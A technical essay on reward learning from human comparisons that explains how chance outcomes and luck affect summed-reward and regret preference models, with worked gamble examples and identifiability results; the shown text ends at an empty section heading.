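# Chance outcomes and luck in reward learning from comparisons

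## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. This is easy for a game with a score, but nobody knows how to write the rule for a robot that should clear a table. A program that maximises a badly written rule tends to learn behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. One alternative is to learn the rule from human judgement. Researchers show a person two short clips of the program at work, ask which is better, repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, and fit a reward function that accounts for the answers.

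Most later work follows the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Paid contractors read a sentence or two about the task, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds on an average comparison. Each experiment used between half an hour and five hours of their time. That was enough to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

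The method assumes that people favour the clip with more reward. When chance affects what happens next, a reckless move that succeeds therefore gets more credit than a careful move that fails.

### States, actions and segments

At each step the agent is in a state s, such as the position of a robot's limbs or the board in a game, and takes an action a. The environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward. This set-up is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

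*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) defines transitions as deterministic if every action in every state leads to one next state with certainty. The environment is stochastic if even one action in one state can lead to more than one next state. For example, a robot whose wheels sometimes slip is in a stochastic environment, and so is someone playing cards.

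In reward learning from comparisons, the true reward r represents what the rater wants, and it is hidden. The learner is the algorithm that estimates r by fitting a reward function r̂ to the rater's choices. Its data are pairs of segments, each labelled with the segment the rater picked or as a tie. A segment σ is a short stretch of behaviour, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, with n actions and n + 1 states, and it includes no reward values.

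### The summed-reward model

The learner needs a rule that connects r to the rater's choices. In the usual one, the rater adds up the rewards within each segment. The sum is the partial return:

R(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

where rₜ is short for r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The rater then picks the segment with the larger sum, with some noise:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)), with logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

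When the reward sums are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being picked. An option whose sum is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose sum is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo rating used in chess to predict who wins from the gap in points. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

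To fit r̂, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gave high probability to the choices that raters in fact made:

loss(r̂) = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ preferred to σ₁) ]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, with P computed from r̂. If the rater chose σ₁, then μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0; for a tie, both are one half. If r̂ currently puts σ₁ ahead by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the rater picked σ₁ and 1.31 when the rater picked σ₂. Training lowers the total by raising the estimated rewards along the chosen segment and reducing them along the other, and the change is larger when r̂ gave the rater's choice a lower probability. The loss pushes up the estimated reward of every step in the chosen segment equally, whether the agent caused the result or got it by luck, and it has no term for how likely the result was. An ordinary reinforcement-learning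 algorithm then trains a policy to maximise r̂.

According to *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), which proposes a different formula, most of the literature still assumes this one, including work on language models. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collects 350 human comparisons of paths driven by a simulated off-road robot and fits a version of the formula that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The robot's motion is partly random, and raters compared runs with the same start, goal and obstacles. One run could therefore look better because of the steering or because of the noise, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

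### What comes after the clip

Partial return counts only the reward within a clip, but viewers often care about what happens after the clip ends. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In a second clip, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet.

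To take account of the future one needs values. The state value V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if the agent takes the best actions from then on. The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a in state s and acting best afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = the average, over the possible next states s′, of r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′)

The advantage of action a in state s is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. As in Knox and colleagues' work, these formulas count a reward the same whenever it arrives and give a finished task a value of zero.

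Two further scores for a segment follow. Regret adds up how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

regret(σ) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

It is never negative, and it is zero when every action was a best action. The change in expected return measures how much better or worse off the agent was at the end, with what it collected on the way included:

change(σ) = R(σ) + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

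Either regret or the change in expected return can replace partial return inside the logistic function, with a minus sign in front of regret because less of it is better. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the change in expected return as a separate third model, a distinction that matters for questions about luck.

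In a small example without chance, each move gives a reward of −1, the goal is five steps away, and each clip shows two moves. One agent walks towards the goal and the other walks away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so under the summed-reward model the rater is equally likely to prefer either clip. But the first agent's state value rises from −5 to −3, so its change in expected return is −2 − 3 + 5 = 0, and its regret is also 0. The second agent ends seven steps from the goal, so its change is −2 − 7 + 5 = −4, and its regret is 4.

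Both scores assume that the rater knows how best to play on from any state, which is a demanding assumption. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a rater who wrongly believes that a grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. This rater prefers the clip in which the agent heads left. If the learner knows the true grid and treats the choice as a judgement about advantage, it infers a large reward at the left edge, which the rater never wanted. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding to the partial return whatever future reward the rater believes will follow, even if that belief is wrong. Assmus and colleagues instead use the future that the rater expects under the policy shown in the clip, arguing that the rater may not know the best policy but can extrapolate this one. Both proposals change whose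 forecast goes into the score, but chance still affects the score because each forecast starts from the state where the clip happened to end.

### Separating the decision from the luck

After the agent has chosen an action, the environment decides which next state follows. The luck term for a step is what the agent got, including the value of where it landed, minus what it could expect when it acted:

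luckₜ = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

Knox and colleagues give this same expression as the effect of random transitions on expected return. For any action, good or bad, its average over the possible next states is zero, because Q* is by definition the average of rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁).

The link between the two scores takes three lines. The difference between the last state value and the first is the sum of the step-by-step differences, because everything in between cancels. So

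change(σ) = Σ [ rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ) ]

Adding and subtracting Q*(sₜ, aₜ) inside each bracket splits the sum in two:

change(σ) = Σ [ Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ) ] + Σ [ rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first sum is regret with its sign reversed and the second is the total luck, which gives

change(σ) = − regret(σ) + Σ luckₜ

If transitions are deterministic, each action has a single possible next state, so Q* averages over one case and every luck term is zero. Change in expected return and negated regret are then equal, as they were for the two walkers. In a stochastic environment, they differ only by the luck terms. A segment of only best actions can therefore have a worse change in expected return than a segment containing a mistake.

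*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows a similar result for a complete run. It treats nature as an imaginary second player who picks the next state after the agent has acted. The total reward then equals the value of the starting state, plus the agent's advantages (skill), plus nature's advantages (luck). This result holds for the values of any policy, not only the best one, and allows for discounting. The paper's reward depends only on the state and action, so its luck term covers only the value of the next state, whereas the luck term above also covers randomness in the reward.

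Luck averages to zero over many draws from the same state and action, but a rater who watches one clip sees only one draw. In a set of clips picked for their good endings, luck is positive on average. The zero average also depends on computing values with the true odds, which a rater may not know.

### A lottery ticket

A lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $1,000. The expected prize is $1, so the expected value of buying is −$1. Not buying is worth $0, so it is the best action and the state value is 0. With one unit of reward per dollar, buying has an action value of −1 and a regret of 1, whether or not the ticket wins. The three possible segments score as follows.

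| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and win | 998 | 1 | 999 |
| Buy and lose | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer's luck averages (1/1,000) × 999 + (999/1,000) × (−1) = 0.999 − 0.999 = 0. In every row the partial return equals luck minus regret, because all three segments start in the same state and end with no further reward to come, so the change in expected return is the partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the dispute between preference models by comparing only full runs. For such comparisons, the models agree when the runs begin and end in the same state, but only if transitions are deterministic, which they are not in the lottery.

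Applying the logistic function to the table gives different preferences for the two kinds of rater. A rater who follows the summed-reward model prefers the winning ticket to no ticket with near certainty, and prefers no ticket to a losing one 88% of the time. A rater who follows regret prefers no ticket to a ticket 73% of the time, whether the ticket won or lost, and has no preference between a winning buyer and a losing one. The summed-reward rater rates the 999 losers in every 1,000 buyers slightly lower than their decision deserved, and the one winner far higher.

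An agent can also make better decisions and get a worse outcome. In a delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of a randomly chosen one. One exit has a sheep on it, which takes away 50 points and ends the run. They compare two paths through the game. The path with the better ending has the higher change in expected return, but the path with the better decisions has lower regret.

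Both kinds of label are informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that partial-return labels show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret labels show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Problems arise when a learner mistakes one kind for the other, or when the labels lack the information it needs to work out the odds.

The evidence has to answer two questions. The first is whether a learner trained on lucky segments ends up with a reward function whose best policy buys lottery tickets. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels are enough to recover the optimal policies and that partial-return labels sometimes are not, but the proof assumes unlimited labels, so it doesn't show how much this matters in practice. The second question is whether raters reward luck in the first place. Psychologists have long studied outcome bias, the habit of rating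 a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which one they judge.

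## A safe action against a gamble: the worked counterexamples

Suppose a rater follows the summed-reward model without error and labels every possible pair of clips as often as the learner likes. Knox and colleagues show that even these labels may not be enough to find the best policy. They state this in Theorem 3.2 as the summed-reward model with noise-free labels not being identifiable, and prove it with one counterexample, which is a single gamble.

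### One choice and three possible clips

The agent chooses once and receives a single reward. The safe action always gives 0. The risky action gives r_win half the time and −10 the other half, so its average reward is (r_win − 10) / 2. The risky action is better if r_win is above 10, and the safe action is better if r_win is below 10.

A rater can see only three different clips: the safe choice, a gamble that won and a gamble that lost. A noise-free rater who compares reward sums prefers the winning gamble to the safe choice and the safe choice to the losing gamble. This order is the same for every positive r_win.

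Now let the true r_win be 11. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, so the agent should take it. But a reward function with r_win = 9 also predicts every label correctly, so its loss is zero, just like the true function's. Under that function, the gamble's average reward is −0.5, and the best policy is always to play safe. More labels don't help, because each one repeats one of three answers the learner already has. A better algorithm doesn't help either, because both values of r_win produce the same data.

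The error can go in either direction. If r_win is 11 and the learner settles on 9, its policy refuses a good gamble and gives up 0.5 per round. If r_win is 9 and the learner settles on 11, its policy takes a bad gamble and loses 0.5 per round. The losses can be much larger, because the order is also the same for r_win = 1 and r_win = 1,000. Gambling when a win pays 1 loses 4.5 per round on average, and refusing when a win pays 1,000 gives up 495. So noise-free labels do not by themselves push a learner towards gambling, and something else has to determine which action it prefers.

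Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) give a nearly identical proof in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for methods of this kind). Their gamble leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the safe action leads to a middle state with reward 0. The safe action is best if the good and bad states have rewards of 0.5 and −1, and the gamble is best if they have rewards of 1 and −0.5, but the noise-free labels are the same in both cases.

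### Order and size

Economists call a scale ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps matter too. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, and finishing times are cardinal. Noise-free comparisons of outcomes give an ordinal scale, but choosing between a gamble and a sure thing requires a cardinal one.

The gamble is worth taking when the chance of winning is above a break-even value. That value is the distance in reward from the loss to the safe outcome, as a fraction of the distance from the loss to the win. It is 10/21, or 48%, when r_win = 11 and 10/19, or 53%, when r_win = 9, so a gamble with even odds is worth taking in the first case but not the second. The order of the three outcomes establishes only that the break-even chance is between 0 and 100%.

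Knox and colleagues trace the problem to the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theory considers a person who ranks lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with stated odds, and not only single outcomes. It assumes that the person can rank any two lotteries, that the rankings are consistent, that small changes in the odds do not cause sudden reversals, and that mixing both lotteries with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged. Such a person behaves as if maximising the average of some utility, and the rankings determine that utility except for the choice of zero and unit. To find the safe outcome's utility relative to winning and losing, one asks what chance of winning would make the person indifferent between the safe outcome and the gamble. Comparisons between single outcomes do not reveal that chance.

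In some random tasks, the order of the results is enough to tell which action is better. This is true when every result of one action beats every result of the other, or when two gambles have the same prizes but one has a better chance of winning. The order isn't enough when one action has both the best result and the worst, because the better choice then depends on the sizes of the results.

### What the usual learner does with these labels

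In the proof, the learner's model contains no noise. In practice, learners fit the logistic formula even when the labels contain no errors. Such labels are common in simulations. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reward learning from comparisons, earlier studies tested their methods on an ideal rater who always picks the larger sum.

Under the logistic formula, each correctly predicted label still adds a little to the loss, and it adds less as the gap between the two fitted rewards grows. The loss therefore has no lowest point, and the fitted rewards keep growing for as long as training runs. Suppose the learner has one label for each of the three pairs. The true rewards of 11, 0 and −10 give a total loss of about 0.00006. The wrong rewards 9, 0 and −10 give a higher loss of 0.00017, but doubling them to 18, 0 and −20 lowers it to 0.00000002, far below the loss of the true rewards.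 Any rewards in the right order can reach a lower loss than the true ones if they are scaled up enough.

The ratio the learner ends up with depends on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a result for linear models trained in this situation with plain gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The parameters grow without limit but settle into a fixed direction, the one that separates the data with the widest margin relative to the size of the parameters. If each of the three outcomes has its own reward, that direction is +1 for the win, 0 for the safe choice and −1 for the loss. The gamble and the safe action are then tied at even odds, whether the truth is 9 or 11.

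A small difference remains between the fitted values of the gamble and the safe action, and it depends on how often raters saw each pair. In the limit for this task, the gamble's fitted value exceeds the safe action's by half the natural logarithm of the ratio of win-against-safe pairs to safe-against-loss pairs. With 200 of the first and 100 of the second, the learner values the gamble at 0.35 more than the safe action, so it gambles. With the numbers reversed, it plays safe. The choice of pairs therefore determines the policy, regardless of the rater's values. Soudry and colleagues add that the fitted rewards approach their final direction very slowly, and that other optimisers, such as Adam, have a different bias. A deep network would add its own biases.

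The reward function's inputs also matter. In the original method, Christiano and colleagues defined the reward on the agent's observation and action, without the state that follows. In a one-step clip, the learner therefore can't distinguish a winning gamble from a losing one. The gamble beats the safe choice half the time, so the learner fits equal rewards to both. If the chance of winning were 60%, the learner would favour the gamble even with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10, an average of −3.4 per round, because it learns which action does better more often. Longer clips reduce the problem because they include the states after the gamble, which can have rewards of their own.

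### Noise that depends on the size of the gap

The obvious objection to the theorem is that real raters make errors, and under the logistic model those errors contain the missing information. If a rater picks the win over the safe choice with odds of e¹¹ to 1, the reward gap is 11, so a learner that knew the exact odds could recover the gap by taking the logarithm.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this in general. If raters follow the logistic rule and the learner has unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, the learner can recover the reward of every transition that can occur. If the raters' choices have no noise, it learns only how the clips rank, which Skalse and colleagues describe as insufficient in stochastic environments. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws the practical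 conclusion that logistic comparisons determine the optimal policy, as long as the rater sees everything that happens. Other human errors can also help the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that in three test environments a robot inferred the reward better from certain irrational choices than from perfectly rational ones, if it had the correct model of the irrationality.

So noise restores identifiability, but it can take many labels to benefit from it. With r_win = 11, the rater picks the safe choice over a win about once in 60,000 labels. With r_win = 9, it happens about once in 8,100. After 1,000 labels of this pair, the chance that it has never happened is 98% in the first case and 88% in the second. If it hasn't, the data look noise-free and the learned rewards again depend on the optimiser's bias.

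The result depends heavily on how large the rewards are compared with the noise. If all rewards are ten times smaller, with a loss worth −1, the best actions stay the same, but the rater picks the safe choice over the win 25% of the time when the win is worth 1.1 and 29% when it is worth 0.9. A learner that already knew the other two rewards could tell these cases apart with about 2,000 labels of that pair. The same problem appears in the upper bound that Wang and colleagues prove on the number of labels their algorithm needs to learn a near-optimal policy. The bound grows with the inverse square of the noise curve's smallest slope. At a gap of 11, the logistic curve is almost flat and that factor is about 3.6 billion. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they suspect that a finer analysis could improve it.

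All of this also depends on the errors having the assumed shape. *B-Pref* includes a simulated rater who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, whatever the size of the gap. If that probability is 10%, the rater prefers the win to the safe choice 90% of the time for any positive r_win, so even unlimited labels can't be used to estimate its size. Christiano and colleagues add 10% random answers to the logistic rule, so the label rates still depend slightly on the size. The rater picks the safe choice over the win in 5.0015% of labels when r_win = 11 and in 5.0111% when r_win = 9. Telling these two rates apart would take about 80 million labels.

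Wang and colleagues show what happens if the learner does not know the noise curve. They take three outcomes and fix the exact frequencies: the best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. A logistic curve explains these frequencies with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve, made of straight pieces, explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now consider a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. It is worth −0.02 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, so the best action depends on a curve that the labels cannot settle. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, which makes the safe action best under both curves; swapping them gives the result that the proof needs.)

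In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise two further difficulties with real data. In data for training language models, raters usually compare each pair of answers only once, so there is no frequency to measure. People will also choose an answer without a spelling mistake over one with it, and a correct medical answer over a dangerous one, nearly every time, so the logistic model gives both improvements the same size. The first difficulty is less serious than it looks, since a learner can estimate a frequency by pooling labels from similar pairs. The second is harder to answer, because pooling only helps if raters hesitate more over the smaller improvement.

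### Clips with more than one gamble

Labels can also reflect the sizes of rewards without any noise, if a clip is long enough. If the agent plays the same round twice within one clip, a clip with one win and one loss has a total reward of r_win − 10, and a clip with two safe choices has a total of 0. A noise-free rater prefers the mixed clip if r_win is 11 and the safe clip if r_win is 9, so that one label is enough to identify the best action.

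Longer clips narrow the range further. With three rounds, comparing two wins and a loss against three safe choices shows whether r_win is above 5, and comparing one win and two losses against them shows whether it is above 20. This fits a result by Skalse and colleagues that the task affects how precisely a noise-free order determines the reward function. In some tasks the order determines everything except the overall scale. In others, any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero produces the same labels.

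However, the number of rounds in a clip has to match the odds. For the lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, a rater would have to compare a clip of 1,000 tickets, one of them a winner, with a clip of 1,000 refusals. No rater will watch that, and in a clip of ordinary length, a win, if there is one, dominates the sum.

### How far the theorem reaches

By Theorem 3.2, noise-free summed-reward labels are not enough in at least one task. If the gamble fits into a clip only once, no learning method can succeed, however many labels it has. The theorem does not show that the usual method fails in every environment with chance outcomes. It also does not cover raters with logistic noise, whose labels do contain information about the reward sizes, though a realistic number of labels may be too few to recover them.

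The problem can also arise without chance, as Knox and colleagues show in a second proof. In a version with simple numbers, an agent can go straight to the end for a reward of −3 or take a two-step detour with the same reward on each step. The detour is better if each of its steps gives −1, and the direct route is better if each gives −2. A rater who sees only one-step clips prefers a detour step to the direct step in both cases. For any fixed clip length, they show how to build a similar task in which the decision unfolds over more steps than the clip contains.

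They identify two further gaps that adding logistic noise doesn't close. The first arises when runs can differ in length, because adding the same constant to every reward can then reverse the best policy. For example, an agent that gets −1 per step hurries to the goal, but it would avoid the goal if it got +1 per step. Raters who compare clips of equal length give the same labels either way, because the constant cancels. Skalse and colleagues' positive result avoids this problem by allowing comparisons between clips of different lengths, including empty ones. The second gap arises when raters compare one-step clips in tasks where later rewards count for less. The labels then don't show how much less, so the learner has to get the discount factor from somewhere else.

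### What a regret rater would say

A rater who judges decisions gives different labels in the same task. If r_win is 11, gambling is the best action and has zero regret, while playing safe has a regret of 0.5. In the noise-free labels, the win and the loss tie, and both rank above the safe choice. If r_win is 9, the safe choice ranks above the win and the loss, which still tie. With this rater, the labels change exactly when the best action changes.

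Logistic noise leaves the contrast intact. The table gives the chance that the rater picks the clip named first.

| Comparison | Reward sums, r_win = 11 | Reward sums, r_win = 9 | Regret, r_win = 11 | Regret, r_win = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win against safe | 99.998% | 99.988% | 62% | 38% |
| Safe against loss | 99.995% | 99.995% | 38% | 62% |
| Win against loss | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 50% | 50% |

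About 60 regret labels are enough to tell 62% from 38% with reasonable confidence, compared with tens of thousands of summed-reward labels.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret labels work in every task, with or without noise. Their proof (Theorem 3.1) assumes only that the rater is more likely than not to pick the clip with less regret, and is indifferent when regrets are equal.

1. With unlimited labels of all pairs, a reward function that minimises the loss must reproduce the rater's choice probabilities exactly.
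2. These probabilities rank all clips by regret. Clips made up only of best actions have zero regret and every other clip has more, so the top of the ranking consists of exactly the clips with no mistakes in them.
3. The fitted reward function produces the same ranking, so the same clips are at its top.
4. An action is a best action in some state if and only if it appears there in one of these top clips. The fitted and the true reward function therefore agree on the best actions everywhere, and so on the optimal policies.

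The second step fails for reward sums because the clip with the highest sum may just have been lucky. The change in expected return has the same weakness, since here, as in the lottery, it equals the reward sum. By contrast, only good decisions reach the minimum regret of zero, so ranking clips by regret is enough to find them.

The rater must already know the odds to give these labels, and the learner needs them to compute regrets under its own reward function. In effect, the rater does the calculation that a learner with outcome labels cannot do.

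Regret labels also lose information, because they rate the win and the loss equally, as they did for the lottery's winning and losing buyers. A reward function that swaps the true payoffs, giving −10 for the win and 11 for the loss, has the same average as the true one at even odds, and so the same regrets. If the chance of winning later rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 8.9 under the true function but −7.9 under the swapped one, so the agent refuses it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any data that depend on the reward only through action values, a learned reward function can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the odds have changed since training. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state the agent lands in, as they do here. Identifiability in Knox and colleagues' sense covers only the environment in which the raters gave their labels.

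### Asking about gambles, or about amounts

The other repair, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is to have the rater compare distributions over runs. In the safe/risky task, the rater chooses between the safe outcome and a coin toss between the win and the loss. Even a rater whose answers contain no noise will choose the coin toss if r_win is 11 and the safe outcome if it is 9. Changing the odds from question to question locates the chance of winning at which the rater is indifferent. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten error-free answers find that chance to within a tenth of a percentage point.

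Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of such comparisons determines the reward function up to changes that don't affect which policies are optimal. These changes include multiplying all rewards by a positive number and potential shaping, which assigns a score to each state and adds the change in score to each reward, so that the additions sum to a constant over a full run. The comparisons also don't determine the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

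Showing a rater a distribution is harder than showing a clip. A coin toss can be described by stating its odds, but a robot's policy has no short list of outcomes. The alternative is to show a batch of runs from each policy, but each batch is a random sample. If the rater compares the totals of ten gambles and ten safe choices, the gambles have the higher total in 62% of batches when r_win is 11 and in 38% when it is 9. Many batches would show the difference, but any single one could mislead the rater.

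Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from labels that only record which answer is better. A change to the model may help on one prompt and hurt on another, and, as in the gamble, such labels don't show whether the gain outweighs the loss. In the safe/risky task, a rater might pay 11 to turn the safe outcome into a win and 10 to turn a loss into the safe outcome, and these two amounts give the learner everything it needs.

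They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five raters, who reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This is good evidence that choices alone do not recover the stated amounts, but weaker evidence that the amounts are right, because the test measures agreement with the same kind of answer the first model was trained on, and the raters never had to pay.

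## When raters judge one thing and the learner assumes another

The theorems about gambles assume that the learner models the rater correctly. In practice the learner uses a fixed formula, and the people who chose it rarely know whether their raters follow it. Raters may judge how a clip turned out or how good its decisions were, and the learner may assume summed rewards or regret. The table shows how each of the four combinations affects the learned behaviour when outcomes depend partly on chance.

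| | Learner assumes summed rewards | Learner assumes regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters judge outcomes** | Right if the reward can depend on the outcome and rater errors reveal the sizes; otherwise the learner may favour whichever action wins more often | Favours whichever action wins more often, even if its average is worse |
| **Raters judge decisions** | Right while the odds stay the same, wrong once they change enough | Right while the odds stay the same, unreliable once they change |

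The worked numbers for the four combinations come from the model definitions, not from any paper. Raters make logistic errors, and each clip shows one round unless stated otherwise.

### Outcome labels, with rewards attached to outcomes

An agent can take a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, or a safe action that pays 0. The gamble pays 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 on average, so the agent should take the safe action. A rater who judges outcomes picks a win over the safe choice 73% of the time and practically never picks a loss over it.

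If the reward function takes the resulting state as an input, the learner can fit one number to each outcome. It can infer from the 73% that a win is worth 1 more than safety. The loss is harder to measure because the rater makes no errors about it, but the learner only needs to know whether it is worse than −9, since that makes the gamble a bad one. A loss of −9 would produce a wrong label about once in 8,100 comparisons, so about 24,000 comparisons without an error would rule it out with 95% confidence.

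The learner will probably refuse the gamble long before that, because training keeps lowering the fitted reward of the loss unless a label contradicts it. This bias helps here, but it means the fitted reward doesn't measure how bad the loss is. If the rare outcome is a prize instead of a disaster, the same bias inflates the prize's fitted reward and pushes the agent towards gambling, even if the gamble is bad.

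Once the rewards are about right, the reinforcement-learning algorithm accounts for luck by weighting the win and the loss by how often they happen, which gives the gamble an average reward of −9.1. If an engineer later reduces the chance of a loss to 0.1%, the same rewards give an average of 0.9, and the agent takes the gamble. So a rater who prefers winning clips does no harm in this case, provided the agent experiences the loss often enough in training to learn its frequency.

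### Outcome labels, with one number per action

The result changes if the learner scores only the action and ignores what followed, as the original method does with one-step clips. A regret learner also ignores the outcome, so it gives a winning and a losing clip the same score.

Such a learner is trained only on how often raters prefer the gamble to the safe choice. Nine clips in ten show a win, and raters pick the gamble in 73% of those comparisons, so they pick it in 0.9 × 73% = 66% of all comparisons. The logistic formula converts 66% into a score 0.65 above that of the safe choice. The agent then gambles every time and loses 9.1 per round on average. Extra labels only make the 66% estimate more precise.

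The size of the loss has almost no effect on these labels. If the loss were 5 instead of 100, the gamble would be worth +0.4 on average and the agent should take it, but raters would choose it 65.9% of the time instead of 65.8%.

The opposite error occurs with a gamble that gives a reward of −1 with probability 0.9 and +100 with probability 0.1. Its average reward is +9.1, but raters prefer it to the safe choice in only 34% of comparisons, so the learner scores it 0.65 below the safe choice. The agent then avoids the gamble and forgoes an average of 9.1 per round. An experiment that usually fails but occasionally leads to a large discovery is a gamble of this kind.

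Clip length can reverse both results. Suppose each clip repeats one action for several rounds. A clip of the first gamble has a 53% chance of containing no loss if it lasts six rounds, and 48% if it lasts seven. One loss outweighs all the wins, so from seven rounds on the raters mostly prefer the safe clip, and the learner refuses the gamble. If the chance of a disaster were 1% per round, clips would need at least 69 rounds to have this effect. Clips of one or two seconds, like those in the original experiments, may well be too short to show a rare disaster often enough to change which clip raters usually prefer.

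### Decision labels read as summed rewards

In this case, the raters judge decisions, but the learner assumes that they add up rewards. In the safe/risky task with r_win = 11, such raters prefer the gamble to the safe choice 62% of the time, whether it won or lost. The learner can fit these labels only by giving the win and the loss the same reward, 0.5 higher than the safe choice. The learned reward function therefore scores losing 10 points as better than losing nothing.

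Although this looks absurd, it produces the right behaviour because gambling is the better action. If the chance of winning falls to 10%, the gamble is worth 1.1 − 9 = −7.9 on average, but both its outcomes still score half a unit above safety, so the agent wrongly keeps gambling.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains in general why the policy is correct. Regret is a sum of advantages with the sign reversed, so a learner that fits a sum of per-step scores to regret labels learns the advantage of each action, which its designers mistake for the reward. If the advantages are exact, this mistake leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so the highest possible total is 0, which requires taking a best action at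 every step. This also holds when transitions are random.

An advantage is easier to learn from than the true reward, because the agent can see at once whether an action was a mistake. In a test on 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less experience with advantages learned from 100,000 regret labels than with the true reward.

Learned advantages can have a serious error, however. As with ordinary rewards, labels for clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every score. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the learner adds 1.5 to both, stepping away and back earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. The agent can repeat this for ever, so it never finishes.

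Knox and colleagues predicted that how well the mistaken reward works depends on the total reward around loops, meaning paths that return to their starting state. The agent avoids ending the task if any loop has a positive total, and tries to end it if every loop has a negative total. They compared agents that treat the learned score as a reward with agents that take the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. Of the other 75, 73 differed in the predicted direction, and in the remaining two both agents were close to optimal. The prediction applies to tasks without chance. For tasks with chance, they suggest that the highest long-run average reward takes the place of the best loop.

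Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let clips run past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each extra step. This moves the best score in each state closer to zero but doesn't completely fix it there. In the conference version (2024), they say that in tasks where runs can vary in length, the mistaken assumption works only with this uncommon change to the data.

The same paper applies the idea to language models. The usual training method compares single replies and then treats each turn of a conversation as if nothing came after it. Ignoring later turns is justified if the learned scores are advantages, which already include the consequences of a reply, but not if they are rewards. The training program is the same under both interpretations. Knox and colleagues note that one reason to still want a true reward function is that it may generalise better when the environment changes,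 which is where the safe/risky example went wrong.

### Decision labels and a regret learner

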